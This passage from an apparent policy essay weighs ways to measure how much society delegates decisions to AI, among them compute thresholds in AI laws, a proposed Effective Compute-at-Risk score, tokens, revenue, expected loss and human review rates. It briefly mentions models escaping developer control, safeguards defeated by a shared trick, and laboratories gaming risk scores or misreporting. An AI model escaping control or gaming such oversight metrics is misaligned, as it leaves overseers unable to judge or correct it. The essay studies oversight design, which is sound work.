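The thresholds legislators have written so far nevertheless use training compute. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission concedes that this lower threshold will misclassify some models, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

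California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold, defining a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The Illinois law and New York's amended law take effect on 1 January 2027, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports, and the heavier duties in Illinois apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. California's definition includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages.

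The laws use these numbers to sort models into classes. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and one trained with ten times as much have the same status under the state definitions, and officials have no reason to add their compute together. The laws also target a particular sort of harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve something like weapons assistance, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The definition would not cover software that wrongly refused benefits to thousands of families, one at a time.

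Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the European threshold may miss the systems a society depends on most, such as small ones built deep into critical infrastructure, while catching large models that hardly anyone uses. The welfare office's software could be a scoring formula trained on a laptop in an afternoon and still decide 45,000 cases a year. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act instead uses reach, applying its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is a closer measure of reliance than training compute, though it still leaves out what the users hand over.

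Hacker and colleagues accept that a compute threshold can be sensible policy, since it gives a clear rule and spares smaller firms. But they argue that lawmakers have treated the threshold as a description of where the danger lies, when it is a convenient limit on who must comply. European officials can partly correct for this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The law's recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows thresholds to reflect how many users a model may affect. But once officials weigh autonomy and users case by case, they are no longer using the FLOP count as their measure.

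### Effective Compute-at-Risk

In the July 2026 proposal that the first section compared with bank capital, Mehta tries to put those judgements into the formula itself. The proposal is part of a larger scheme called the Macro-Prudential Early Warning and Response System. The scheme covers only internal systems because most product rules apply only when a model is released.

It has two layers. In the first, laboratory staff, outside researchers and government testers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model is escaping control. A government coordinator passes each report to a specialist team with a response already planned. The coordinator also looks for patterns that a single laboratory would miss, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models within a short period.

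The second layer scores each system and ties the scores to restrictions. The score for potential damage is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is training compute. A measures autonomy from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system seen in the industry so far. R, also from 0 to 1, measures reach, which is the share of other systems and users the model could affect if it pursued the wrong goals, relative to the most widely deployed model.

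Mehta works through a hypothetical "Model X", a research agent inside a large laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has many tools, a lasting memory and the ability to work on long tasks, but it can't deploy code on its own authority, so A is 0.70. About 400 researchers use it, which would suggest a tiny reach, except that it also writes to an automated software pipeline on which other systems depend. Mehta therefore sets R at 0.15:

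3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls below it. However, the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the model can access, and Mehta gives each judged factor a range: 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. The scheme uses the upper ends, so that secrecy costs the laboratory something:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

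Now Model X is in the top tier. The lower ends of the ranges would have given a score of 1.65 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. Training compute is 3 × 10^26 in all three calculations, so the entire difference comes from the judged factors. Changing reach alone to 0.24, with autonomy still at 0.70, would also move the model into the top tier. No one can determine from the laboratory's chip records whether that software pipeline's reach should be 0.15 or 0.24.

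Two more scores determine how strictly the laboratory must treat the model. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who depend on the laboratory or have limited access. Model X's 1,680 hours of testing come to 588 weighted hours, short of the 1,000 the example requires. The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. It therefore loses access to the pipeline until an independent audit, and the laboratory can't give it more users or tools in the meantime. These limits are illustrative, and Mehta expects a pilot to set the real ones.

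Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way the scheme could fail, since laboratories would have a strong incentive to lower their scores without lowering the risk. The main remedy is a set of standard tables, so that any trained evaluator would give the same system the same factors, much as the Basel rules set minimums for banks' own risk estimates. Laboratories would have to publish their own score beside the standard one, and outside auditors could challenge the factors and penalise serious misreporting. Mehta also argues that a laboratory couldn't gain by testing less, because too few hours of testing would bring stricter controls.

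The tables would make scores more consistent, but someone must still decide what goes in them, and evaluators can agree on a wrong number. The missing hours also look easier to make up than Mehta suggests. An hour by the laboratory's own testers counts as 0.3, so the laboratory could make up Model X's missing 412 weighted hours with about 1,370 more internal hours, which is less than one employee's working year. Mehta wants to discount hours that repeat earlier testing, so whether this shortcut worked would depend on how well evaluators did that. More testing would not change the robustness score, so it would not be enough on its own to lift all the controls.

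Mehta acknowledges several limits to the comparison with Basel. AI lacks a balance sheet, market prices and an emergency lender. Credit cycles also last for years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or quarters, which leaves supervisors little time to form a judgement. The American agencies that Mehta has in mind as hosts currently have no power to demand incident reports. The lack of an emergency lender seems the most serious of these limits, because nobody has an equivalent for a misaligned model that has spread.

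A more basic limitation of ECAR as a measure of delegation is that it scores a model by the damage the model could do, and decisions affect the score only indirectly, through autonomy and reach. The welfare office's laptop formula would score close to zero because it took almost no compute to train, and multiplying by A and R can only lower the score. This is acceptable in a scheme for leading laboratories, but it makes the score unusable as a unit for everyone else.

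### How the unit drifts

Training methods and data keep improving, so developers get more ability from each FLOP every year. A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 3 a year, and higher estimates reach about 6. After two years, a model as capable as today's would need one ninth of the compute at the lower rate and one thirty-sixth at the higher.

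| | Compute for a fixed level of capability | After two years at 3× a year | After two years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| US state threshold | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

Developers could thus match the capabilities of a model that just meets the European threshold two years later, using far less compute than the threshold requires. More models may also reach the threshold over the same period, because developers keep building bigger clusters. The threshold then picks out the largest training runs of the day, which may be what a legislator wants, but it no longer marks a fixed level of capability.

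Money limits drift too. If a law requires banks to report payments above $10,000 and nobody updates the figure, inflation of 3% a year takes about 6% off its real value in two years. Reducing the limit to a ninth of its original real value would take about 74 years at that rate. Inflation also gradually brings payments of smaller real value above a fixed money limit, whereas better algorithms gradually allow capable models to be trained with too little compute to reach a fixed compute limit.

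The bank's capital ratio mostly avoids this problem because it divides dollars by dollars, so a change in what a dollar buys affects both amounts. A compute limit is not a ratio, so nothing cancels the drift. The alternative is to index the limit, as governments index pensions to prices. But a price index follows the cost of a known basket of goods, and a compute index would need a basket of abilities, along with the least compute anyone has needed to produce each. That amount probably falls much faster for some abilities than for others. If a regulator assumed it fell by a factor of 3 each year when it actually fell by a factor of 6, the threshold would be four times too high after two years.

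Existing laws leave the adjustment to officials. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, and California's law provides for a yearly review. The consolidated text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Hacker and colleagues also find it odd that the Act ties systemic risk to the "most advanced" models, because an older model can drop out of the class when newer ones overtake it, even if its use and risks haven't changed.

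ECAR's scale can shift for two reasons. First, Mehta's C is "effective" training compute, which usually means compute adjusted for better algorithms, but the paper gives no method for making the adjustment. Second, autonomy and reach are relative to the current leaders, so both fall when the leaders move ahead. If a new system made Model X look half as autonomous by comparison, A would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and Model X's score would halve without any change to Model X. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for watching the industry as a whole, but it would be awkward for measuring whether an organisation depends on AI more than it did last year.

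### Tokens as a measure of work

The compute used in running a model has a convenient everyday measure. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Suppose each loan decision takes 2,000 tokens, enough for a short form and a brief answer. Each triage decision takes 50,000, because the model reads the patient's medical history, and each benefit decision takes 20,000. (These figures are invented, like the organisations.)

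| Organisation | AI decisions a year | Tokens per decision | Tokens a year | Share of AI decisions | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 800,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 billion | 85% | 21% |
| Hospital | 100,000 | 50,000 | 5.0 billion | 11% | 67% |
| Welfare office | 45,000 | 20,000 | 0.9 billion | 5% | 12% |

The three organisations' decisions for the year use 7.5 billion tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP to make all these decisions, less than a six-thousandth of the training compute at the European threshold. A regulator who tracked only training runs would therefore not notice if the three organisations stopped using AI.

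The hospital has by far the largest share of tokens because medical histories are long. It may well also be the most exposed, since its mistakes can kill, but its token count isn't evidence of that. A patient who arrives unconscious with no papers might take 1,000 tokens to assess, while a regular visitor with a sprained wrist and a thick file might take 100,000.

The ranking is also easy to reverse. If the welfare office's software started rereading the whole file at each of the 20 steps in a case, it would use about 400,000 tokens per decision and 18 billion a year. The office would then rank above the hospital, even if every claimant received the same answer as before.

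Token counts also include work on decisions that people still make themselves, and don't distinguish it from work on delegated decisions. The lender's officers still decide 200,000 applications. If they asked a model to go through the supporting documents first, at 40,000 tokens an application, that would add 8 billion tokens, five times what the lender uses for the loans its software decides.

OpenAI provided an extreme case in September 2026. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set AI agents to work on whether the equations of fluid motion allow a smooth flow to break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The company's answer was that they do. The group of agents that produced this answer had around 10,000 running at once, and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours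 putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

The work on this problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much text full-time. The output is 26 times what the invented hospital uses in a year, or enough for 2.6 million triage decisions. The true gap is wider because the hospital's figure also includes the text its model reads.

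OpenAI could be said to have delegated one decision (the proof), 2.7 million (the messages), or far more (the choices about what to try next). There were about 48,000 output tokens for every message, so by this measure one agent writing to another counts roughly as much as the hospital's software deciding how soon a patient sees a doctor. People still made several of the decisions that shaped the work. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave different groups different versions, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and had the best ideas from each group passed to the others.

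Instead of work volume, Pistillo and colleagues would use measures that include a different count of compute, the amount that AI agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. A laboratory might let its agents start any experiment below 10^21 FLOP without asking, then raise the limit to 10^23. The measure would reflect this hundredfold increase even if the agents had not yet used the higher limit.

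A compute allowance seems the most useful way to count compute here, because it measures the agents' permission in units of the resource they are permitted to use. It works in an AI laboratory because chips are the scarce resource there. The hospital's software allocates places in a queue and the welfare office's allocates income, so we would learn very little about either from a compute allowance.

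### How compute does on the five tests

Compute is the easiest measure so far for an outsider to count, because training runs are large and few, and the supplier of a rented model usually has a record of tokens that can be compared with the customer's. Smaller systems are harder to count. A scoring formula or an old set of benefit rules may use no tokens at all, and an organisation that runs a model on its own machines may have the only log.

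Token counts can be added, within limits. Models split text into tokens differently, and a token takes far more computation in a large model than in a small one, so a careful total would convert everything to FLOP first. The result would be a good measure of computation, but not of how much people depend on AI decisions.

Compute fails as a measure of changes in dependence over time, although it looks more comparable than the automated share because an arithmetic operation is the same in a hospital as in a bank. If the welfare office reported half as many FLOP as last year, it might have returned half its cases to the clerks or switched to a more efficient model.

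Token counts are linked to harm only within one unchanged system. If the lender's software decides twice as many similar loans, its tokens and its expected mistakes should both double. The link does not hold between organisations. Even inside the hospital, a longer file uses more tokens but does not mean the patient is sicker.

Compute fails the last test even if nobody cheats. The hospital pays by the token, so someone in its finance department will eventually suggest giving the model a summary of each patient's history instead of the full record. If an ordinary database program can produce summaries that cut each decision from 50,000 tokens to 5,000, the hospital's yearly total falls by 90%, to 0.5 billion tokens, the lowest of the three. The model still decides how soon 100,000 patients see a doctor, but with less information.

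## Counting money: revenue, assets and expected loss

Money seems a steadier measure than tokens, since the hospital's income wouldn't fall if its software read shorter files. Money could also supply the missing numerator, because a failure can use up a cash reserve.

Bank regulators already use money to measure exposure to bad decisions and broken systems. They call this operational risk, and it covers losses from fraud, error, failed systems or outside events. It isn't tied to a particular loan or bond. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour in 2012 because of a fault in one automated trading algorithm. Knight's balance sheet had no entry for this potential loss.

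### How regulators charge for operational risk

Under Basel II, the package before Basel III, the simplest method used a bank's income as a stand-in for this risk. The Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach* gives the rule:

required capital = 15% × average annual gross income over the last three years

Gross income is net interest plus other net income such as fees, before the bank subtracts its running costs. Banks leave out any year when it is zero or negative. Suppose the small bank from the first section had gross income of $30m in two years and minus $6m in the third. It averages the two positive years and needs $4.5m of capital. Averaging all three would lower the requirement to $2.7m, making the bank look safer because it had a bad year.

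The bank multiplies the charge by 12.5 (the inverse of the 8% minimum capital ratio) and adds the result, $56.25m, to its risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio falls from 13.3% to 11.2% (40 / 356.25).

The committee arrived at 15% by comparing the total capital it wanted banks to hold with their total income. That could make the industry total about right, but it doesn't show that income tracks risk at any particular bank. KPMG (2014) reports that the committee came to consider it invalid to assume that operational risk rises in proportion to revenue, and that it considered the charges too low on average. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2014) proposed a "statistically superior" indicator to replace gross income. It also found that a bank's size was a significant driver of risk, while its mix of business lines was not.

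The Canadian Bankers Association disagreed in its comments on the proposal, arguing that some lines of business are inherently riskier than others and that the rule should continue to reflect this. It blamed the old percentages on poor data from the early 2000s and thought regulators should improve the existing method before spending resources on another proxy.

The Basel Committee still adopted another proxy. Under its *Standardised approach*, part of Basel III, banks calculate a "business indicator" from their interest, service and financial income and expenses, averaged over three years. They then apply a percentage to each band of the indicator, as with tax brackets: 12% on the first €1bn, 15% on the part between €1bn and €30bn, and 18% on anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €2bn starts with a charge of €120m + €150m = €270m.

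Banks above €1bn then adjust the charge for their own history:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L / B)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. B is the charge from the brackets, and L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. If the €2bn bank lost €18m a year, L would equal B and the multiplier would be 1. If it lost €36m a year, the multiplier would be 1.24 and the charge about €335m, so doubling the losses adds only about a quarter to the charge. National supervisors may also switch the adjustment off.

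So the calculation is still based on income of some kind, even though banks have far better records of their losses than anyone has of losses from AI decisions. The committee improved the proxy and added a correction, but did not find a direct measure of the risk.

### Revenue from AI-run processes

The 15% rule is easy to apply to revenue from AI-run processes, meaning services in which AI makes the main decision. For the three invented organisations, it gives:

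| Organisation | AI decisions a year | Revenue from AI-run processes | 15% charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 800,000 | $180m | $27m |
| Hospital | 100,000 | $30m | $4.5m |
| Welfare office | 45,000 | $0 | $0 |

The 15% is only an illustration here, since there is no industry-wide level of AI capital from which to derive a rate. The revenue figures also depend on a judgement that banks don't have to make when they report their total income. Hospitals sell treatment, and triage is one step towards it. The hospital's $30m comes to $300 for each patient its software ranked. If the average bill is $1,500, someone has decided that triage accounts for a fifth of it. Counting the whole bill would give revenue of $150m and a charge of $22.5m, close to the lender's.

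Revenue also measures refusals poorly. The lender earns interest and fees on the loans its software approves, and little or nothing on those it refuses. If the software began wrongly refusing thousands of good applicants, the lender's exposure as measured by revenue would fall.

The zero for the welfare office is a worse problem. The office decides whether 45,000 households get an income, but it has no revenue because it sells nothing. Courts, border agencies and tax authorities sell nothing either. One alternative is to measure cost, as national statisticians do for government services that have no price. But software is usually cheaper than clerks, so the office's figure would drop as it delegated more. Another is to count the money that the decisions control. If a typical benefit is worth $8,000 a year, 45,000 decisions control up to $360m, twice the lender's revenue. A fair comparison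 would then have to count the lender's loans instead of the income from them. This measure would also give no figure for the hospital's triage software, because it allocates places in a queue.

Adding up revenue along a supply chain also counts the same money more than once. Suppose the lender pays $20m to a software company, which pays $8m to the developer of the underlying model, which pays $5m to a cloud company. If all four report their revenue from AI-run lending, the total is $213m, though borrowers paid only $180m. If the lender bought the software company, the total would drop to $193m, even though every loan would be decided as before.

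National accountants avoid this double counting by using value added, which is each firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for supplies. The four firms' figures would be $160m, $12m, $3m and $5m, which add up to $180m. But the lender could then lower its own figure by buying in more of the work. The Basic indicator approach prevents banks from doing this, because a bank may not deduct the fees it pays to outsourcing companies. A bank that receives such fees must count them too. The Basel Committee accepted some double counting as a result, which does no harm as long as nobody adds the banks' charges together. Anyone who wants a total for society would have to choose between a measure that adds up correctly and one that firms can't easily lower by outsourcing.

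The third failure is that revenue can fall with prices while the number of AI decisions stays the same. If competition forces the lender to halve its fees, its revenue from AI-run processes drops to $90m and its charge to $13.5m, although the software still makes 800,000 decisions. A three-year average would only delay this drop, with a charge of $22.5m in the first year. AI makes such a fall in prices fairly likely, because software reduces the cost of each decision and competitors may pass the saving on. Even if the lender handed its remaining 200,000 decisions to software, it would report less revenue than before, because a million decisions at the new price of $112.50 bring in $112.5m, compared with $180m before the price cut.

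Economists routinely correct revenue for price changes, and they could do the same for AI revenue. But the correction requires a price per unit of output, which here means a price per decision. To calculate it, they would again have to decide whether a welfare case contains one decision or 20.

### The assets of firms that depend on a provider

Another approach is to measure the size of whatever relies on an AI system instead of what anyone pays for it. Financial regulators in the European Union already do this for technology providers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risk in finance. It allows the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities to designate a provider as critical and oversee it directly. The European Union's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022) lists four criteria:

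- the effect on financial services if the provider failed on a large scale, given how many financial firms it serves and the total value of their assets
- how important those firms are to the financial system
- whether they rely on the provider for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how difficult the provider would be to replace

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets two thresholds for an initial screening of providers. In at least one category of firms, such as banks or insurers, a provider must support critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms, and those firms must hold at least 10% of the category's assets. In a hypothetical country with 50 banks, a provider that serves six banks holding 30% of all bank assets meets both thresholds. A provider that serves 20 small banks holding 4% of the assets meets only the first,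 though it has over three times as many clients.

The provider must also serve institutions that officials regard as systemically important, and at least 10% of the firms in a category must have no alternative to it or find it very difficult to switch. For providers that pass, the authorities use a second stage to judge matters that are harder to count, such as how badly an interruption would affect the firms' work.

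The authorities made their first designations on 18 November 2025, using registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) counts 19 designated companies, including cloud, data centre and network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. The authorities must update the list every year, but as of 2 December 2026 it still included no pure AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2026). The official who runs the joint oversight told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. Britain has a similar regime. Its first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026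 and covered Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

Dependent assets have an advantage over revenue. If a provider halves its prices, the banks that rely on it stay the same size, so the measure doesn't change. A model that earns its developer little could still score highly if large banks depended on it. But a bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines may have no contract to put in the register, so the authorities could miss that dependence.

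The measure is too coarse to show how much a bank delegates. Suppose the small bank uses a provider's software for lending, which counts as a critical function. All $1,000m of its assets count towards the provider's share whether the software decides 10% of the loans or 90%. If the bank relies on three providers for critical functions, the same $1,000m counts towards all three providers' shares, so the shares of all providers together can exceed 100%. This doesn't matter for DORA, because the authorities assess one provider at a time. They add up balance sheets only to decide which of the three authorities should lead the oversight of a provider.

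Outside finance, assets are mostly a poor guide to dependence. A bank's assets roughly indicate how much business it does, but the hospital's assets are buildings and scanners. The welfare office may own little beyond furniture, though its claimants depend on it for their rent.

### Expected loss

Revenue and assets are both proxies for the harm a failure might do. Expected loss estimates that harm directly, by multiplying the probability of a failure by the damage it would cause. For many similar decisions, it is the number of flawed decisions multiplied by the average damage from each.

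If 1% of the AI decisions in each of the three organisations are flawed, the lender makes 8,000 flawed decisions a year. At $500 of damage each, its expected loss is $4m. The welfare office makes 450, and at $6,000 each its expected loss is $2.7m. These rates and amounts are invented too. The office no longer scores zero, and each of its decisions counts for more than one of the lender's, as it should.

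Suppose that 990 of the hospital's 1,000 flawed decisions do no lasting harm and each of the other ten leads to a death. If the hospital counts the compensation it expects to pay, at $300,000 a death, its expected loss is $3m, which is between the other two. If it uses $10m a death, roughly the value American agencies use when they assess safety rules, its expected loss is $100m, about 15 times the other two combined. Someone must choose a dollar value for a life before the hospital can be compared with the lender in money, and the ranking depends on the value chosen.

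The result also depends on whose loss is counted. The $6,000 is a loss to the claimant. For the welfare office, a wrongful refusal saves money unless the claimant appeals. The operational losses that banks record under Basel III are losses to the bank, such as legal settlements, write-downs and repair costs, minus any money recovered. Banks may also leave out events that cost them less than €20,000. These rules make sense for keeping a bank solvent, but an organisation that applied them to AI decisions would leave out most of the people it had wronged.

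AI insurance is too new to have a settled exposure base. Policies for cyberattacks and technology errors may cover some AI failures. Insurers generally price these policies by starting with the customer's annual revenue and adjusting for its industry, its security and the maximum payout. The prices therefore have the same faults as revenue as a measure of dependence, although insurers can correct them as claims come in. Some insurers also guarantee a model's performance. They test the model, agree on an error rate and pay if the model does worse. The price of a guarantee depends on the test results and the agreed payout, so it is close to a true expected loss. But the loss it measures is the payout set in the contract, which may be far less than the harm to the people affected.

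An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. One AI system might cost its owner $4m every year, and another nothing for 99 years and $400m in the hundredth. Both have an expected loss of $4m a year, but only the second could bankrupt a firm with $100m in reserve. Bank losses are closer to the second pattern. In the American data that McLemore and Mihov use, the average bank lost $181m a quarter to operational failures, with a standard deviation of $645m, and a few catastrophic events accounted for much of the total. Anyone setting a capital requirement would need an estimate of the rare large losses as well as the average.

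Some harms have no usable price under either measure. People can lose the ability to appeal to someone who can change a decision, clerks can forget how to do the work, and officials can come to depend on a system they can no longer question, all without changing the assets or expected losses of the firms involved. The gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues may not involve any errors. The welfare office's software could decide every case correctly, and so have an expected loss of zero, even if the office could no longer function without it.

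### AI and losses at American banks

McLemore and Mihov offer some of the best evidence on whether more AI goes with larger losses. They studied 36 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banking groups, from 2010 to 2018. These companies held about 82% of the industry's assets at the end of the period. They have to report their operational losses to the Federal Reserve in detail, and the sample contains 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 each.

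They measured investment in AI by the share of a company's employees with AI skills, a method that Tania Babina and colleagues had developed. Babina's team first searched job advertisements for skills that employers often requested alongside machine learning and related fields, then looked for AI terms in the job titles, job descriptions, patents and publications on people's résumés. For example, a "Senior Machine Learning Developer" counts as an AI worker.

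An increase of one standard deviation in this share was associated with 24% higher operational losses per dollar of assets. That amounts to $68,416 a quarter for every $1bn of assets, or about $12m a quarter for the median company. The number of unusually large losses was also 22–30% higher. The effect was weaker at companies with stronger risk management, but the data on risk management covered only 17 of the 36 companies. Those data ended in 2013, so the researchers carried the last values forward.

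Banks with a poor record might invest in AI to improve it, which would reverse cause and effect. McLemore and Mihov therefore compared companies by how many of their science and engineering staff in 2010 had come from universities with strong AI research. These companies could hire AI specialists more easily once demand grew, for reasons that presumably had little to do with their later losses. The result held in this comparison, and also when they controlled for earlier losses and the universities' strength in computer science generally, which makes a causal effect more plausible. But with only 36 companies, it is hard to rule out that those with such recruiting links differed in some other way.

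For an exposure measure, the timing of the losses may matter more than their size. McLemore and Mihov found that losses rose about a year after a company increased its AI staff, but found no significant effect later. They suggest that the companies had trouble fitting new systems to old ones and then adapted. If so, the losses come from the change to AI rather than from the amount of AI a company has. With an exposure base, expected loss should depend on the amount, so a lender that delegates 800,000 decisions every year should have roughly the same expected loss from them every year. The sample is too small to show that the later effect is zero, but the findings give little support for a fixed charge per unit of AI.

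The AI measure also counts specialists rather than decisions made by AI. A bank could employ hundreds of specialists to build tools that only advise its staff, or employ none and buy software that decides every loan. The losses that increased also only loosely match those one would expect from delegating decisions to AI. The increase came from outside fraud, system failures, and breaches of duty to clients, which would include discriminatory lending. The increase in losses from transaction processing failures, where one might expect many automated errors to appear, was not statistically significant.

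The data end in 2018, before banks had today's language models, and McLemore and Mihov warn against extending the result to other risks. They cite research in which AI adoption was associated with fewer bad loans. A bank could therefore make better lending decisions with AI while losing more money to fraud and outages, and a single measure of its AI exposure would have to combine both effects.

### Labour's share of national income

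For a whole economy, one could use the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to profits, rent and interest. In many rich countries it is between half and two-thirds. It would fall if AI systems took over work and their owners kept the savings. In an invented economy, workers receive $600bn of a national income of $1,000bn, or 60%. If software replaces people who earn $60bn and nobody else's pay changes, the share falls to 54%.

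The labour share is a rough guide to how much the economy still pays for people's work, so it comes closer than any company's revenue to measuring what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Statistical agencies already publish it, often with data going back decades, and calculating it doesn't require defining what counts as a decision.

But many other things change labour's share of income. Ordinary machinery can lower it as much as AI can. It also falls when house rents or oil profits rise faster than wages, when large firms gain the power to charge more, or when manufacturers send their most labour-intensive work abroad. In a recession it often rises, because profits fall before employers cut pay and jobs. Statisticians also have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is profit on the van and tools, and different methods produce different estimates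 of the share.

The share can also stay the same while delegation grows. If the welfare office's clerks find jobs in care homes at the same pay, total wages don't change, but software now decides who gets benefits. In effect, the measure weights each decision by the salary of whoever used to make it. Handing a central bank's interest-rate decisions to an AI system would remove perhaps ten salaries from the national total, fewer than automating a small call centre would.

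We could therefore learn very little about AI from a fall of two or three percentage points. A fall from 60% to 30% within a decade would be hard to explain without AI, but by then people would hardly need the statistic to see the change.

### Money against the five tests

Money can be counted where accountants already record it. An auditor can confirm how much a lender took in from loans, but the share attributable to AI is the lender's own estimate. Expected loss is even harder to measure, because someone has to find out how many decisions were flawed, including those nobody complained about.

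Expected losses are easier to add together than any measure so far. The lender's $4m and the welfare office's $2.7m make $6.7m, even if both use the same model and fail on the same day, because averages always add. Revenue can be added only after removing payments between firms.

Dollar amounts are less comparable across countries than they look. An American hospital may bill $300 for triage that a British public hospital provides free to the patient, so the same software making the same decisions would generate $300 in revenue in one country and none in the other. Expected loss has the same problem when it is based on compensation, because courts in different countries award very different amounts for the same injury.

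The best reason to use expected loss is that it is defined in terms of harm. Revenue tracks harm only while prices, error rates and the kind of decision stay the same.

Revenue fails the last test whenever prices are cut, and expected loss depends on who estimates it. Basel II allowed some banks to use their own models to calculate operational risk, and Basel III withdrew the option. Supervisors can at least compare a bank's estimate with its record of past losses. The hospital could halve its expected loss by assuming that its software's mistakes cause five deaths a year instead of ten. An outsider would struggle to prove that assumption wrong, because when a very sick patient dies, a triage mistake is rarely the only cause.

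## Counting human checks: how often and how well people review AI decisions

The expected losses in the last section assumed that nobody catches a mistake before it does damage. If reviewers at the welfare office found and corrected a tenth of its software's flawed decisions, the office's expected loss would fall from $2.7m a year to $2.43m. Organisations that want to show they have AI under control often cite such reviews, usually by reporting how many decisions a person looked at. That number is easy to produce, but it doesn't show whether the person noticed any mistakes.

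### Coverage, catch rate and detection

Review coverage is the share of AI decisions that a person checks. The catch rate is the share of flawed decisions that a reviewer notices among those reviewed. Together they determine the end-to-end detection rate, which is the share of all flawed AI decisions that someone catches:

end-to-end detection rate = review coverage × catch rate

The table gives invented figures for the three organisations, again assuming that 1% of their AI decisions are flawed:

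| Organisation | AI decisions reviewed | Review coverage | Catch rate | Detection rate | Flawed AI decisions | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 40,000 | 5% | 60% | 3% | 8,000 | 240 |
| Hospital | 50,000 | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Welfare office | 9,000 | 20% | 50% | 10% | 450 | 45 |

The hospital reviews its software's decisions most often but catches the smallest share of mistakes. Its reviewers check the software's rankings for half of the patients and miss 98% of the mistakes in those rankings. This could happen if they see only the notes the software used and can't examine the patient, which gives them little reason to disagree.

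The formula assumes that flaws are spread evenly between the decisions people review and the ones they don't. Without that assumption, the detection rate is the share of flaws that reach a reviewer multiplied by the catch rate. If the lender sent its reviewers the 5% of applications that looked most doubtful, and these contained 40% of all flaws, it would detect 24% of all flaws (40% × 60%) with the same staff. If the welfare office sent its reviewers the simplest 20% of cases, and these contained only 4% of all flaws, its detection rate would drop from 10% to 2%.

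Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the same product to work out how much review a system needs to reach a target. If quality means the share of decisions that are correct, then

required coverage = (target quality − quality without review) / (share of flawed decisions × catch rate)

In Azevedo's example, the software is right 55% of the time, the target is 80%, and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see. To reach the target, they must review 0.25 / (0.45 × 0.65), or 85%, of the software's output. If they caught only 50% of the errors, they would have to review 111% of the output, so even reviewing all of it would not be enough.

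Suppose each of the three organisations wanted to halve its flaws, raising quality from 99% to 99.5%. The lender would have to review 83% of its AI decisions and the welfare office all of them. The hospital would have to review 2,500%, which is impossible. The formula assumes the catch rate stays constant however much people review, which is optimistic when a team's workload doubles.

Azevedo also describes how review can hide the quality of the software. If software is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, the final results are right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the 90% might give the software more authority or dismiss some of the reviewers. To judge either decision, the manager would need a record of how often the software was right before review.

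### Two published figures

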